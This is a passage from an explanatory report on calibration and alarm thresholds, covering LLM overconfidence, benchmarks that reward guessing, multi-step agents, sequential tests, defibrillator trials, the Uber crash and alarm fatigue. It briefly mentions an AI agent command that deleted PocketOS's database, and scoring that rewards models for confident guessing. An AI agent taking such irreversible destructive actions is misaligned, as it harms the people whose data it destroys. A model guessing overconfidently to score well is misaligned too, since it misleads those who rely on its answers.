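Part of the overconfidence may come from reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards preferred answers. A language model first learns to predict text, which pushes it toward calibration because a model that consistently gave its predictions too much probability could improve its training score by lowering those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after this first stage, but less well after reinforcement learning.

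Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software repairs work, so the incentive applies to coding agents too.

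They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a target of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer and a wrong answer scores 4 less, the same ratio as for the repair reports.

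*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost all of them and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. When the questions included an explanation of how wrong answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

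The researchers also had four leading models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to use this method. The experiment demonstrates that incentive, but it is still unknown how much of today's overconfidence the incentive causes, since nobody has compared otherwise identical models developed under the two kinds of scoring.

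Some leaderboards have started to reward abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives 5% of the weight in its model-ranking index to avoiding wrong answers on a test of factual knowledge, but accuracy on the same test still counts for twice as much.

### Whether newer models are better calibrated

The best models of 2026 are better calibrated than most earlier ones, at least on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models available in June with two leading models from July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Most of the June models were overconfident, by up to 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 had the best Brier score, 0.070, against 0.098 for the best June model. But the July models were at most 12.4 points more confident when they were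 right than when they were wrong, so their confidence is a weak guide to which judgments need checking.

A newer model isn't always an improvement. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having seen a particular place or object. Someone who guessed among the four options and stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105, but five models scored worse than the guesser would. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, which matters for fast systems because designers often choose small models for speed. The Brier score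 also rewards accuracy, so these differences don't reflect calibration alone.

The wording used to ask a model for its confidence also matters. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a way of asking that improved calibration in nearly all the models it tested. This method reduced accuracy in older models but not in the newest flagship models.

Models have also become better at abstaining, though unevenly. Artificial Analysis scores models on a factual test by subtracting the percentage of questions they get wrong from the percentage they answer correctly. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score is 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Some of that rise comes from models knowing more.

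Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly and mostly abstained on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. A plant that chose its model by accuracy would get the one that guesses much more often.

### Agents that take many steps

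Confidence is harder to use when an agent has a long task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and correctly states that each is 98% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, 67% of its runs will be free of errors. If all the errors fall in the same runs, the figure is 98%, and if no run has more than one error, it is 60%. The confidence in each step is calibrated in all three cases, so you can't work out the chance that the whole run will succeed from it alone.

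Lin and colleagues established this point formally and also found that errors at different steps were linked in real agent runs. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

A good estimate at the end of the run would also come too late to prevent an early mistake. Lin and colleagues argue that a designer needs to know at each step whether intervening would change the outcome. A high chance of failure doesn't justify interrupting an agent if a person couldn't help. Before an irreversible step, though, even a small chance of failure may justify a pause.

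Acting on doubts during a run can save money too. In Shaikh's simulation, a small model that could hand over partway through a task reached 96% accuracy at about a fifth lower cost than one that always finished its answer first. The simulation assumed the signals of success and failure followed a known pattern, but Shaikh also found an advantage at equal cost in a first test with two real coding models.

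Calibration matters most on the steps just before irreversible actions, such as the command that deleted PocketOS's database, so designers need to test those steps separately. They may have few cases to test on. Anthropic's 52 real dangerous actions would be too few to give a reliable estimate for even one row of a calibration table.

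## How long to wait for more evidence

When one reading is inconclusive, a system can often take another. The second reading gives it better evidence, but a real fault keeps developing in the meantime. The designer therefore has to set both how strong the evidence must be and how long the system may wait for it.

Suppose the pump system takes two readings of every pump and averages them. If the errors in the readings are independent, they partly cancel, and d′ rises by a factor of √2, from 3 to 4.24. At the best threshold, the system then misses 0.8 faults a day instead of 3.1 and stops 23 healthy pumps instead of 62. The daily cost falls from 216 to about 63.

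That saves 153 units a day, or about 15 for each of the ten faults, so waiting is worthwhile unless the delay adds more than that to the damage from each fault. In the original example, a fault does no damage for the first ten minutes, so waiting one minute for a second reading adds no damage. If damage instead built up evenly at 5 units a minute, the second reading would be worth waiting for only if it arrived within about three minutes.

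### Wald's sequential test

Reading every pump twice is wasteful because the first reading is often enough to decide. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction.

After each reading, the system takes the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio and adds it to a running total. For the pumps, this logarithm is 3 × score − 4.5, so a score of 1.5 adds nothing, a score of 2.5 adds 3, and a score of 0.5 subtracts 3. The system shuts the pump down if the total reaches an upper bound and leaves it running if the total reaches a lower bound. It takes another reading if the total is between the bounds.

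The bounds depend on the error rates that the designer will tolerate. If α is the tolerated false alarm rate and β the tolerated miss rate, then

upper bound = ln[(1 − β)/α]

lower bound = ln[β/(1 − α)].

A share 1 − β of the faults should reach the upper bound, but only a share α of the harmless cases, so the evidence at that point should be (1 − β)/α times as probable from a fault as from a harmless case. The same reasoning gives the lower bound. Both formulas are slightly approximate because the total usually jumps past a bound instead of landing on it, which tends to make the real error rates lower than the tolerated ones.

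Suppose the plant tolerates a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or about ten false shutdowns a day, and a miss rate of 5%, or one missed fault every two days. The bounds are 6.86 and −3.00. The system shuts a pump down immediately if its first score is above about 3.8 and clears it if the score is below about 0.5. A first score of 2.5 gives a total of 3.0, which is between the bounds, so the system reads the pump again. If the second score is 2.9, the total rises to 7.2 and the system shuts the pump down. If the second score is 0.4, the total falls to −0.3, and a third score of 0.5 would bring it to −3.3 and clear the pump.

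A test with a fixed number of readings would need three from every pump to achieve these error rates. Wald's test needs about 1.4 on average from a healthy pump and 2.2 from a faulty one. The errors would cost at most about 35 units a day, compared with 63 if every pump were read twice.

However, the test has no deadline of its own, and a series of middling scores could keep it running past the ten minutes. The designer has to add a time limit and a rule for what happens when it runs out. Under the cost formula, the system should then shut down a pump if the evidence so far is at least 20 times as probable with a fault as without one, which means a total of 3.0 or more.

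### Readings that repeat the same error

These gains depend on each reading bringing new information. If a loose mounting makes a vibration sensor read high, it will probably still read high a minute later. When the errors in two readings have a correlation of r, averaging them gives

d′ = 3 × √[2/(1 + r)].

The table shows the daily cost for the pumps, first with a threshold that accounts for the correlation between readings and then with software that wrongly treats them as independent.

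| Correlation between errors | d′ | Cost, correlation allowed for | Cost, independence assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 143 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 3.08 | 203 | 277 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 216 | 307 |

A correlation of 0.5 removes just over half of the benefit. At 0.9, waiting hardly helps, and software that assumes the readings are independent does worse than it would with a single reading, because it counts the same evidence twice. A reading from a different kind of sensor can therefore be more useful than several from the first sensor. Spacing the readings further apart may also help, though it uses more of the ten minutes.

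### Delay timers and deadbands

Most industrial alarms use simpler devices. An on-delay timer raises the alarm only after the signal has stayed above the limit for a set time or number of readings. The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes an electric motor, which normally draws a large current for a moment when it starts. The same current would be a problem if it lasted. An off-delay timer keeps the alarm on until the signal has stayed below the limit for long enough.

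Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, derives formulas for how such timers trade errors against delay. Suppose the timer needs n readings in a row above the limit to raise the alarm and n in a row below it to clear the alarm. If p is the chance that a reading from healthy equipment exceeds the limit, the false alarm rate, here the share of normal running time during which the alarm is on, is

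false alarm rate = a/(a + b), where

a = pⁿ⁻¹ × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] and b = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − pⁿ).

The same formula gives the missed alarm rate if p is instead the chance that a reading during a fault stays below the limit. If h is the chance that a reading during a fault exceeds the limit, and the timer starts from zero, the alarm comes on average

(1 − hⁿ)/[(1 − h) × hⁿ] − 1

readings after the first one taken during the fault. Adnan's full version of this formula also allows for a timer that is already partway through its count when the fault begins.

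In his worked example, a sensor takes one reading a second. Readings vary around 0 in normal operation and around 2 during a fault, and the limit is 0.67. The designer wants a false alarm rate of at most 4%, a missed alarm rate of at most 3% and an average delay of at most six readings.

| Readings in a row | False alarm rate | Average delay, in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.3 |
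| 3 | 6.4% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.7 |

Only a timer of four readings meets all three requirements. If the designer had required an average delay of three readings, no timer at this limit would have worked, and the plant would have needed a better sensor or looser requirements.

Adding a timer can make a system worse if the designer keeps the old threshold. Suppose the pump system has time for two readings and shuts a pump down only if both exceed the old threshold of 2.50. False shutdowns almost disappear, but the system now misses more than half of the faults, and the daily cost rises from 216 to 261. Lowering the threshold to about 1.6 reduces the cost to 107. Averaging the two scores does much better, at 63, because the timer doesn't account for how far each score is above or below the threshold. For example, a score of 1.5 followed by a score of 5 is very strong evidence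 of a fault, but the timer wouldn't shut the pump down because the first score is below 1.6.

A deadband is meant to keep an alarm from flickering on and off while a noisy signal hovers around the limit. It raises the alarm at one limit and clears it at a lower one. Adnan's formula for the false alarm rate is p/(p + c), where p is the chance that a normal reading exceeds the upper limit and c is the chance that it falls below the lower one.

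The pump system could sound an alarm at 2.50 instead of stopping the pump, and clear the alarm at 1.50. During a fault, the alarm would then start about 6 times per 100 readings, compared with 21 times if both limits were 2.50. The average delay before the first alarm would hardly change, and the false alarm rate would rise only from 0.62% to 0.66%. A deadband, the gap between the two limits, therefore reduces repeated alarms about the same fault but doesn't make the system better at telling faults from harmless cases.

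The formulas for timers and deadbands also assume independent readings. A sensor that drifts slowly upward can stay above the limit for enough readings in a row to outlast a timer that would easily filter out random noise.

### Defibrillators that wait longer

The MADIT-RIT trial was an unusually direct test of waiting, using implanted defibrillators. Its patients had a high risk of a deadly heart rhythm but had never had one. If a patient's heart rate stayed too high for a set time, the device treated it with a burst of small, painless electrical pulses (pacing), then with a shock if pacing failed. A fast rhythm that starts in the upper chambers of the heart can look like a dangerous one from the lower chambers, so devices often treat it by mistake.

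The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* reports the results of a trial that randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings. The times in this table are the delays before therapy at each heart rate, in beats per minute.

| Setting | 170–199 | 200–249 | 250 or more | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
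|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s | 20% | 6.6% |
| Higher cutoff | No therapy | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 4% | 3.2% |
| Longer delay | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s | 5% | 4.3% |

The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups, was 0.21 for inappropriate therapy with the higher cutoff and 0.24 with the longer delay, so both settings cut the rate of first mistakes by more than three quarters. For death, the hazard ratio was 0.45 (P = 0.01) with the higher cutoff and 0.56 (P = 0.06) with the longer delay. The evidence of fewer deaths meets the usual standard of P < 0.05 for the higher cutoff and falls just short of it for the longer delay.

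Most of the avoided mistakes were inappropriate pacing. It was the first mistaken therapy for 17% of patients with conventional settings, compared with 2% with the higher cutoff and 3% with the longer delay. A shock was the first mistaken therapy for 4%, 2% and 3% respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance. But the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* also counts every patient who had an inappropriate shock at any point. There were 31 with conventional settings, 14 with the higher cutoff and 15 with the longer delay, and both reductions were significant.

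The new settings also reduced therapy for rhythms that did come from the lower chambers, from 22% of patients to 9% and 6%. Since the share who needed a shock for such a rhythm barely changed, many of the slower episodes must have ended by themselves. Standard counts of hits and misses don't account for this, so treating a rhythm seconds before it would have stopped counts as a hit even though the patient gains nothing.

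Waiting risked letting patients faint before the device acted. Fainting was not significantly more common in either group, but the trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the risk. The hazard ratios were 1.32 and 1.09, with 95% intervals extending to 2.47 and 2.05.

The drop in deaths is harder to explain. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the trial's 71 deaths. Patients who had received an appropriate shock were about six times as likely to die as others, and those who had received inappropriate therapy were 2.6 times as likely. Patients whose only therapy was appropriate pacing had no detectable extra risk, but with so few deaths the estimate is imprecise (hazard ratio 1.02, interval 0.36 to 2.88).

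Shocks can injure heart muscle, but a failing heart also causes more of the rhythms that lead to shocks, so the sixfold figure may mostly reflect how ill these patients were. Appropriate shocks were about equally common in all three groups, so they can't explain the difference in deaths. The settings reduced pacing far more than shocks, so the American College of Cardiology's review suggests that inappropriate pacing may do more harm than doctors had thought.

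The later analysis gives that explanation only limited support. The risk of death was 2.0 times as high with conventional settings as with the higher cutoff after adjustment for therapy, and about 2.2 times as high without it. If needless therapy had caused most of the extra deaths, the adjustment should have removed more of the difference. The percentages correspond to only 34 deaths with conventional settings and 16 with the higher cutoff, so chance may have exaggerated the benefit.

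A later trial, ADVANCE III, compared longer and shorter detection times in 1,902 patients. Longer detection again reduced therapy, but the difference in deaths was not significant. Even so, in 2015 an international group of heart rhythm societies issued new guidance for patients who had never had a dangerous rhythm. It advised doctors to set these devices to wait for 6 to 12 seconds or 30 heartbeats, and to start therapy at a cutoff of 185 to 200 beats per minute.

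This advice holds even if the survival benefit isn't real. Waiting is the better setting if it prevents most needless therapy without clearly increasing fainting or death. Cardiovascular Business' *AHA* reports that Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic, in an editorial on the original trial, also recommended waiting instead of favoring quick detection.

### The one-second pause in Tempe

MADIT-RIT used shorter delays for faster heart rhythms. A patient with a heart rate of 180 might wait a minute for therapy, but at 250 or more, when the heart may pump hardly any blood, even the "longer delay" was 2.5 seconds. By contrast, Uber's test car in Tempe paused for one second no matter how little time was left before the collision.

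The last useful moment to act is the time of the harm minus the time the action needs to work. A car traveling at 39 mph needs roughly 22 meters to stop if it brakes hard, at about 0.7 g. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.25 seconds. Uber's software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which left no time to wait for more evidence.

By a rough calculation, full braking at that moment would have cut the impact speed to under 10 mph, or to about 20 mph if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to reach full force. After a one-second pause, the brakes could hardly have slowed the car.

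The pause would have been easier to justify if the car had made good use of the four seconds since it first detected the pedestrian. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and had to predict her path again with almost no history. In Wald's terms, it kept resetting the running total to zero, and a system that does this can wait a long time without accumulating much evidence.

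Uber had also removed a backup by switching off the Volvo's own automatic emergency brake during computer control, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to the preliminary findings reported by Fortune (2018). Only the human operator could then brake during the pause, and handing control to a person takes time too. The NTSB named the operator's failure as the probable cause, with Uber's safety practices among the contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to putting the operator first, arguing that a loss of attention was inevitable after the car had completed the test route 72 times. The pause gave the software no useful evidence and used up time in which braking could have reduced the harm.

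False alarms were a concern, since sudden hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. But a fixed pause is a poor remedy when the car can't tell whether it has a second to spare. A better rule would have let the car check again only while it could still stop in time, and brake at least partly after that.

### Warning before braking

While it waits, a system can take a mild, reversible action, such as running a doubtful pump slowly. This is worthwhile when

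probability of a fault × damage prevented during the wait > cost of the mild action.

Suppose damage to a faulty pump builds up at 5 units a minute, a second reading takes a minute, and running a pump slowly until then causes a loss of 0.2 units but prevents the damage. Slowing the pump is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 0.2/5, or 4%, which corresponds to a score of about 2.7. With the bounds from the sequential test, the system would leave a pump alone at scores below 0.5, read it again at full speed between 0.5 and 2.7, slow it and read it again between 2.7 and 3.8, and shut it down above 3.8.

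Slowing every doubtful pump would be a mistake. About 3,000 healthy pumps a day score between 0.5 and 3.8, and slowing all of them would cause a loss of around 600 units, more than having no system would. In MADIT-RIT, the same concern applies to pacing, which is milder than a shock but was the therapy that devices most often gave needlessly.

Cars commonly warn the driver before they brake. The US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a sound and a red symbol when a collision is impending, then automatic braking when it is imminent. The car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from speeds of up to 50 mph without any help from the driver. In tests at up to 62 mph, the tester also presses the brake about one second after the warning. The higher speed limit in these tests shows that the warning is meant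 to let the driver add braking before the car has to stop by itself.

The rule includes two tests for false alarms, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes in roads, which can register on radar as an obstacle. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles 4.5 meters apart. In both tests, the automatic brakes must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to the driver's own braking. Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows a car by about 5.5 mph, so the limit allows brief, light braking.

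The false alarm tests set no limit on warnings. That fits the cost rule, since a needless beep does little harm, at least until drivers start ignoring the beeps. The tests do check for needless braking, but only from two known causes. They don't measure how often a car will brake needlessly over thousands of miles of ordinary driving, which a designer would need to know to weigh false alarms against prevented crashes.

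The rule is not yet in force for new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted it in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), carmakers asked the agency to reconsider, won only small changes and went to court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025.

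On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, but 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency completes the change. In a statement quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

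A later deadline means some people will have crashes that automatic brakes would have prevented, but if carmakers tune the brakes in a hurry to pass the collision tests, the cars may stop too readily for harmless objects. NHTSA is now asking the public and the industry for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

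## How people respond to unreliable alarms in experiments

The pump example has so far assumed that the operator answers every call in time and never makes a mistake. Under the two-threshold rule, the operator gets about 425 calls a day, 98% of them about healthy pumps. In decades of psychology experiments, many participants stopped answering alarms that were often false.

### Two detectors in a row

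Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the machine and the person as two detectors. The machine raises an alarm, and the person then examines the data and confirms or dismisses the alarm. They showed that the pair won't get the best results with the threshold that would be best for the machine alone, which is the one designers usually choose.

If the person looks only at flagged cases, and the errors of the two are independent, then

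hit rate of the pair = machine's hit rate × person's hit rate.

The same holds for the false alarm rate. A person who can only dismiss alarms works like the vibration test described earlier, so the system should flag more cases than it would act on alone. For the pumps, the best threshold for an automatic shutdown is 2.50, but with an operator who makes no mistakes, the system should start alerting the operator at 1.73.

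A lower threshold also produces more calls, which may make the operator less careful. Suppose the operator recognizes 90% of the faults when there are 100 calls a day but only 60% when there are 425. With a limit of 100 calls, the system shuts down the most suspicious pumps itself, so only about 4.9 faults a day depend on the operator. The daily cost would be 139 units with a flawless operator, and missing a tenth of these faults raises it to about 163. With 425 calls, about 8.4 faults depend on the operator, and the daily cost is about 261. The threshold that produces 425 calls would suit a tireless operator, but here it is worse than having no operator, which costs 216. Sorkin and Woods likewise concluded that designers can gain a lot by adjusting the machine to the operator's workload.

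About 8.4 of the ten daily faults are among the 425 calls. If the operator checks every call but recognizes only a share h of those faults, the daily cost is

94 + 418 × (1 − h).

This is below 216 only if h is above about 71%. If the operator catches a smaller share of faults than that, the plant is worse off than under full automation. The calculation assumes that the operator never stops a healthy pump. If the operator wrongly stopped 5% of healthy pumps, the break-even share would rise to about 76%.

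The operator also has a threshold, and a call should lower it. To justify shutting down a pump chosen at random, the evidence has to be 20 times as probable from a faulty pump as from a healthy one. Faults are about 20 times as common among pumps that trigger a call as among pumps in general, so after a call the operator should stop the pump if independent evidence favors a fault even slightly. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a 2022 preprint, describes earlier research suggesting that people move their thresholds in the direction of a machine's advice, but by less than they should. People similarly adjust too little for base rates and payoffs.

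The operator's evidence helps most when it differs from the machine's. In Elvers and Elrif's *Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (1997), people and an alarm monitored information that was separate, partly shared or identical. The more information they shared, the worse the pair was at detecting problems. An operator who only rechecks the vibration reading that triggered the alarm will add little.

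### Compliance and reliance

People can lose trust in a system's alarms, in its silence, or in both. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) distinguishes compliance, which is acting as an alarm advises, from reliance, which is taking no action while it is silent. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence is right. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. At a threshold of 2.50, 90% of alarms are false but silence is right 99.97% of the time, so a pump operator would have good reason to doubt the alarms and little reason to doubt the silence.

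In some experiments, however, false alarms damaged both. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. For one group, the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of 40 trials without a failure. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with a perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds. Students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds.

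The false alarms also worsened tracking while the alarm was silent, apparently because the students kept looking at the gauge. They did not need to, since this alarm never missed a failure. Another group's alarm missed 32 of 40 failures but never sounded falsely, and those students still responded to it as fast as the students with the perfect alarm.

False alarms might do more damage than misses only because people notice them more easily. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this by telling 60 students after every trial whether they had been right. The students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green light as advice. In two of the groups, the green light was right 90% of the time. The group whose red light was right 95% of the time relied on the green light, but the group whose red light was right only 75%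 of the time did not. Making both kinds of error equally visible therefore didn't remove the effect of false alarms on reliance. Varying how often the green light was right had no clear effect on compliance with the red one.

The students also did worse than the lights they were using. The better lights had a d′ of 3.03 on their own, while students who could see both the light and the image reached only 2.39 in their last block of trials. They would have done better by simply obeying the light.

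### Ignoring alarms

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond slowly or not at all to an alarm because many earlier alarms were false. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek studied it in four experiments with 256 students (*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, 2014). The students played chemical plant operators, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked about six containers of the finished product a minute.

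The system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The researchers changed only the base rate of bad containers, from 5% to 81%, which gave predictive values from 0.1 to 0.9. Students practiced with feedback, and then the researchers told them exactly how often the system was right. A correct decision about a container earned two points, and either kind of error lost two.

In the first experiment, 56 students had to accept or reject each container without any way to check the alarm. The table shows how they responded to alarms in the second of two blocks.

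| Predictive value | Students | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some | Answered at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At a predictive value of 0.1, the students answered about 16% of alarms on average. If the pump operator answered 16% of the calls, chosen at random, the plant's daily cost would be about 409, nearly twice the cost of full automation.

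The second experiment let 80 other students check alarms by leaving the arithmetic for about eight seconds to see data that always showed whether the container was bad. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more of the alarms. Students made the right decision for 98% of alarms at a predictive value of 0.1, but for only 82% at 0.7, because they trusted more alarms without checking.

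The checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with predictive values of 0.5 or below, students completed about 61 orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. Students also treated the two kinds of error differently, although both lost the same number of points. Many accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm and rejected the container unchecked when 90% of alarms were true, but students would rarely accept a 10% risk of a miss when 90% of alarms were false.

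In the third experiment, the check was harder and took about 14 seconds, but the 60 students checked only slightly less often. In the fourth, the researchers gave another 60 students an extra task, and the cry-wolf effect returned. The 12 students whose alarms had a predictive value of 0.1 left most of them unanswered, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Students at 0.3 still checked most alarms.

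For a plant, these results suggest that giving operators data to check is worthwhile only if they also have time to use it. Where nobody can check an alarm, Manzey and colleagues argue, a system whose alarms are mostly true might as well act by itself, because people will nearly always obey it. Their threshold, a predictive value of 50%, is suitable when acting on a false alarm does as much harm as ignoring a true one. For the pumps, acting on an alarm is worthwhile above a predictive value of only about 2%.

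When misses are dangerous and most alarms are false, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, as airlines already do for cockpit collision warnings. This rule takes away the operator's choice, so it makes sense only if obeying a false alarm does little harm.

### Answering in proportion or all at once

In the first experiment, the average response rate roughly matched the alarms' predictive value, as though students answered 30% of alarms when 30% were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in which most participants seemed to match probabilities, while only about 10% answered nearly all alarms or nearly none.

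Matching is a poor strategy if you have no way to tell true alarms from false ones. At a predictive value of 0.3, someone who answers 30% of alarms at random will be right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time, while someone who ignores them all will be right 70% of the time. When the two kinds of error have unequal costs, matching can be far worse. If a pump operator confirms every shutdown proposed at the 2.50 threshold, the daily cost is 216. If the operator confirms only 10% of them, because 10% are justified, it rises to about 472.

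Averaging across participants also makes matching look more common than it is. In Manzey's first experiment, 35 of the 56 students ended up answering almost all alarms or almost none. The others answered a larger share of alarms than the share that were true, for example 66% when half were true.

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, observed people moving toward these extremes. They gave 41 students 100 trials of a joystick task combined with a search for people in drone photographs. About 70% of the alarms were true, and students could look at the photographs before deciding. In the first 25 trials, four students followed at least 90% of alarms without checking. By the last 25, 16 did so, while 15 followed almost none without checking. The average rate of unchecked compliance was 54%, which described few of the students well. (The 15 weren't necessarily ignoring alarms,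 since some may have checked each one.)

A plant that measures only its average alarm response rate could make the same mistake. An average of 50% could mean that everyone answers half the alarms, or that one shift answers all of them and another answers none, and these situations need different remedies.

### When false alarms do little harm

Lowering an alert's threshold can help people even though it causes more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. Twelve pilots used an alert that produced as many misses as false alarms. Another 12 used an alert with a lower threshold, which produced four false alarms for every miss.

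The lower threshold gave better results on both tasks. The pilots' d′ for spotting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the other group, and their average tracking error was about 11% smaller. Fewer misses probably let them ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. However, they responded more slowly to conflicts in some conditions, such as when the tracking was easy.

This result is less of a challenge to the cry-wolf effect than it seems, because the predictive value fell only from about 78% to about 70%, well above the range in which Manzey's students ignored alarms. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to much lower thresholds, and they couldn't fully explain such a large gain in accuracy. Colcombe, whose dissertation describes four experiments with a similar traffic display, found that more false alarms made people worse at tracking and at a memory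 task.

Better evidence comes from professionals at work. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar data on 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft coming too close together. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across control centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

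The companion paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) also found no link between a center's false alert rate and aircraft coming too close to each other. It compared only five centers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. But the result fits Manzey's second experiment. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, so they don't need to guess whether an alert is true. More than half of these alerts were also true.

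Other air traffic alerts are much less reliable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at centers handling en route aircraft were nuisances. In one West African airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). Controllers' calm response to alerts that were 45% false can't show how they would respond to these less reliable ones.

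Some researchers have looked for a general level of reliability below which an alarm isn't worth having. Schuler and Yang cite Wickens and Dixon's synthesis of 20 studies, which found that people did worse with automation than without it when it was correct less than about 70% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe point out that people may keep using such automation anyway.

The 70% break-even point covers all of a system's judgments, including when it stays silent, so it isn't a target for predictive value. When events are rare, almost any system exceeds 70%, even one that never sounds an alarm. The break-even point may be useful for tasks like those in the experiments, where events were common, but it can't show whether the pump operator will keep responding to alarms.

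### Why better operators get worse alarms

The controllers who acted before an alert sounded illustrate how good operators can make an alarm less reliable. Good operators prevent many of the events that the alarm should detect. This lowers the base rate of those events, so a larger share of the remaining alarms is false. Meyer and Bitan (2002) analyzed this problem in *Why better operators receive worse warnings* and demonstrated it in a process control experiment.

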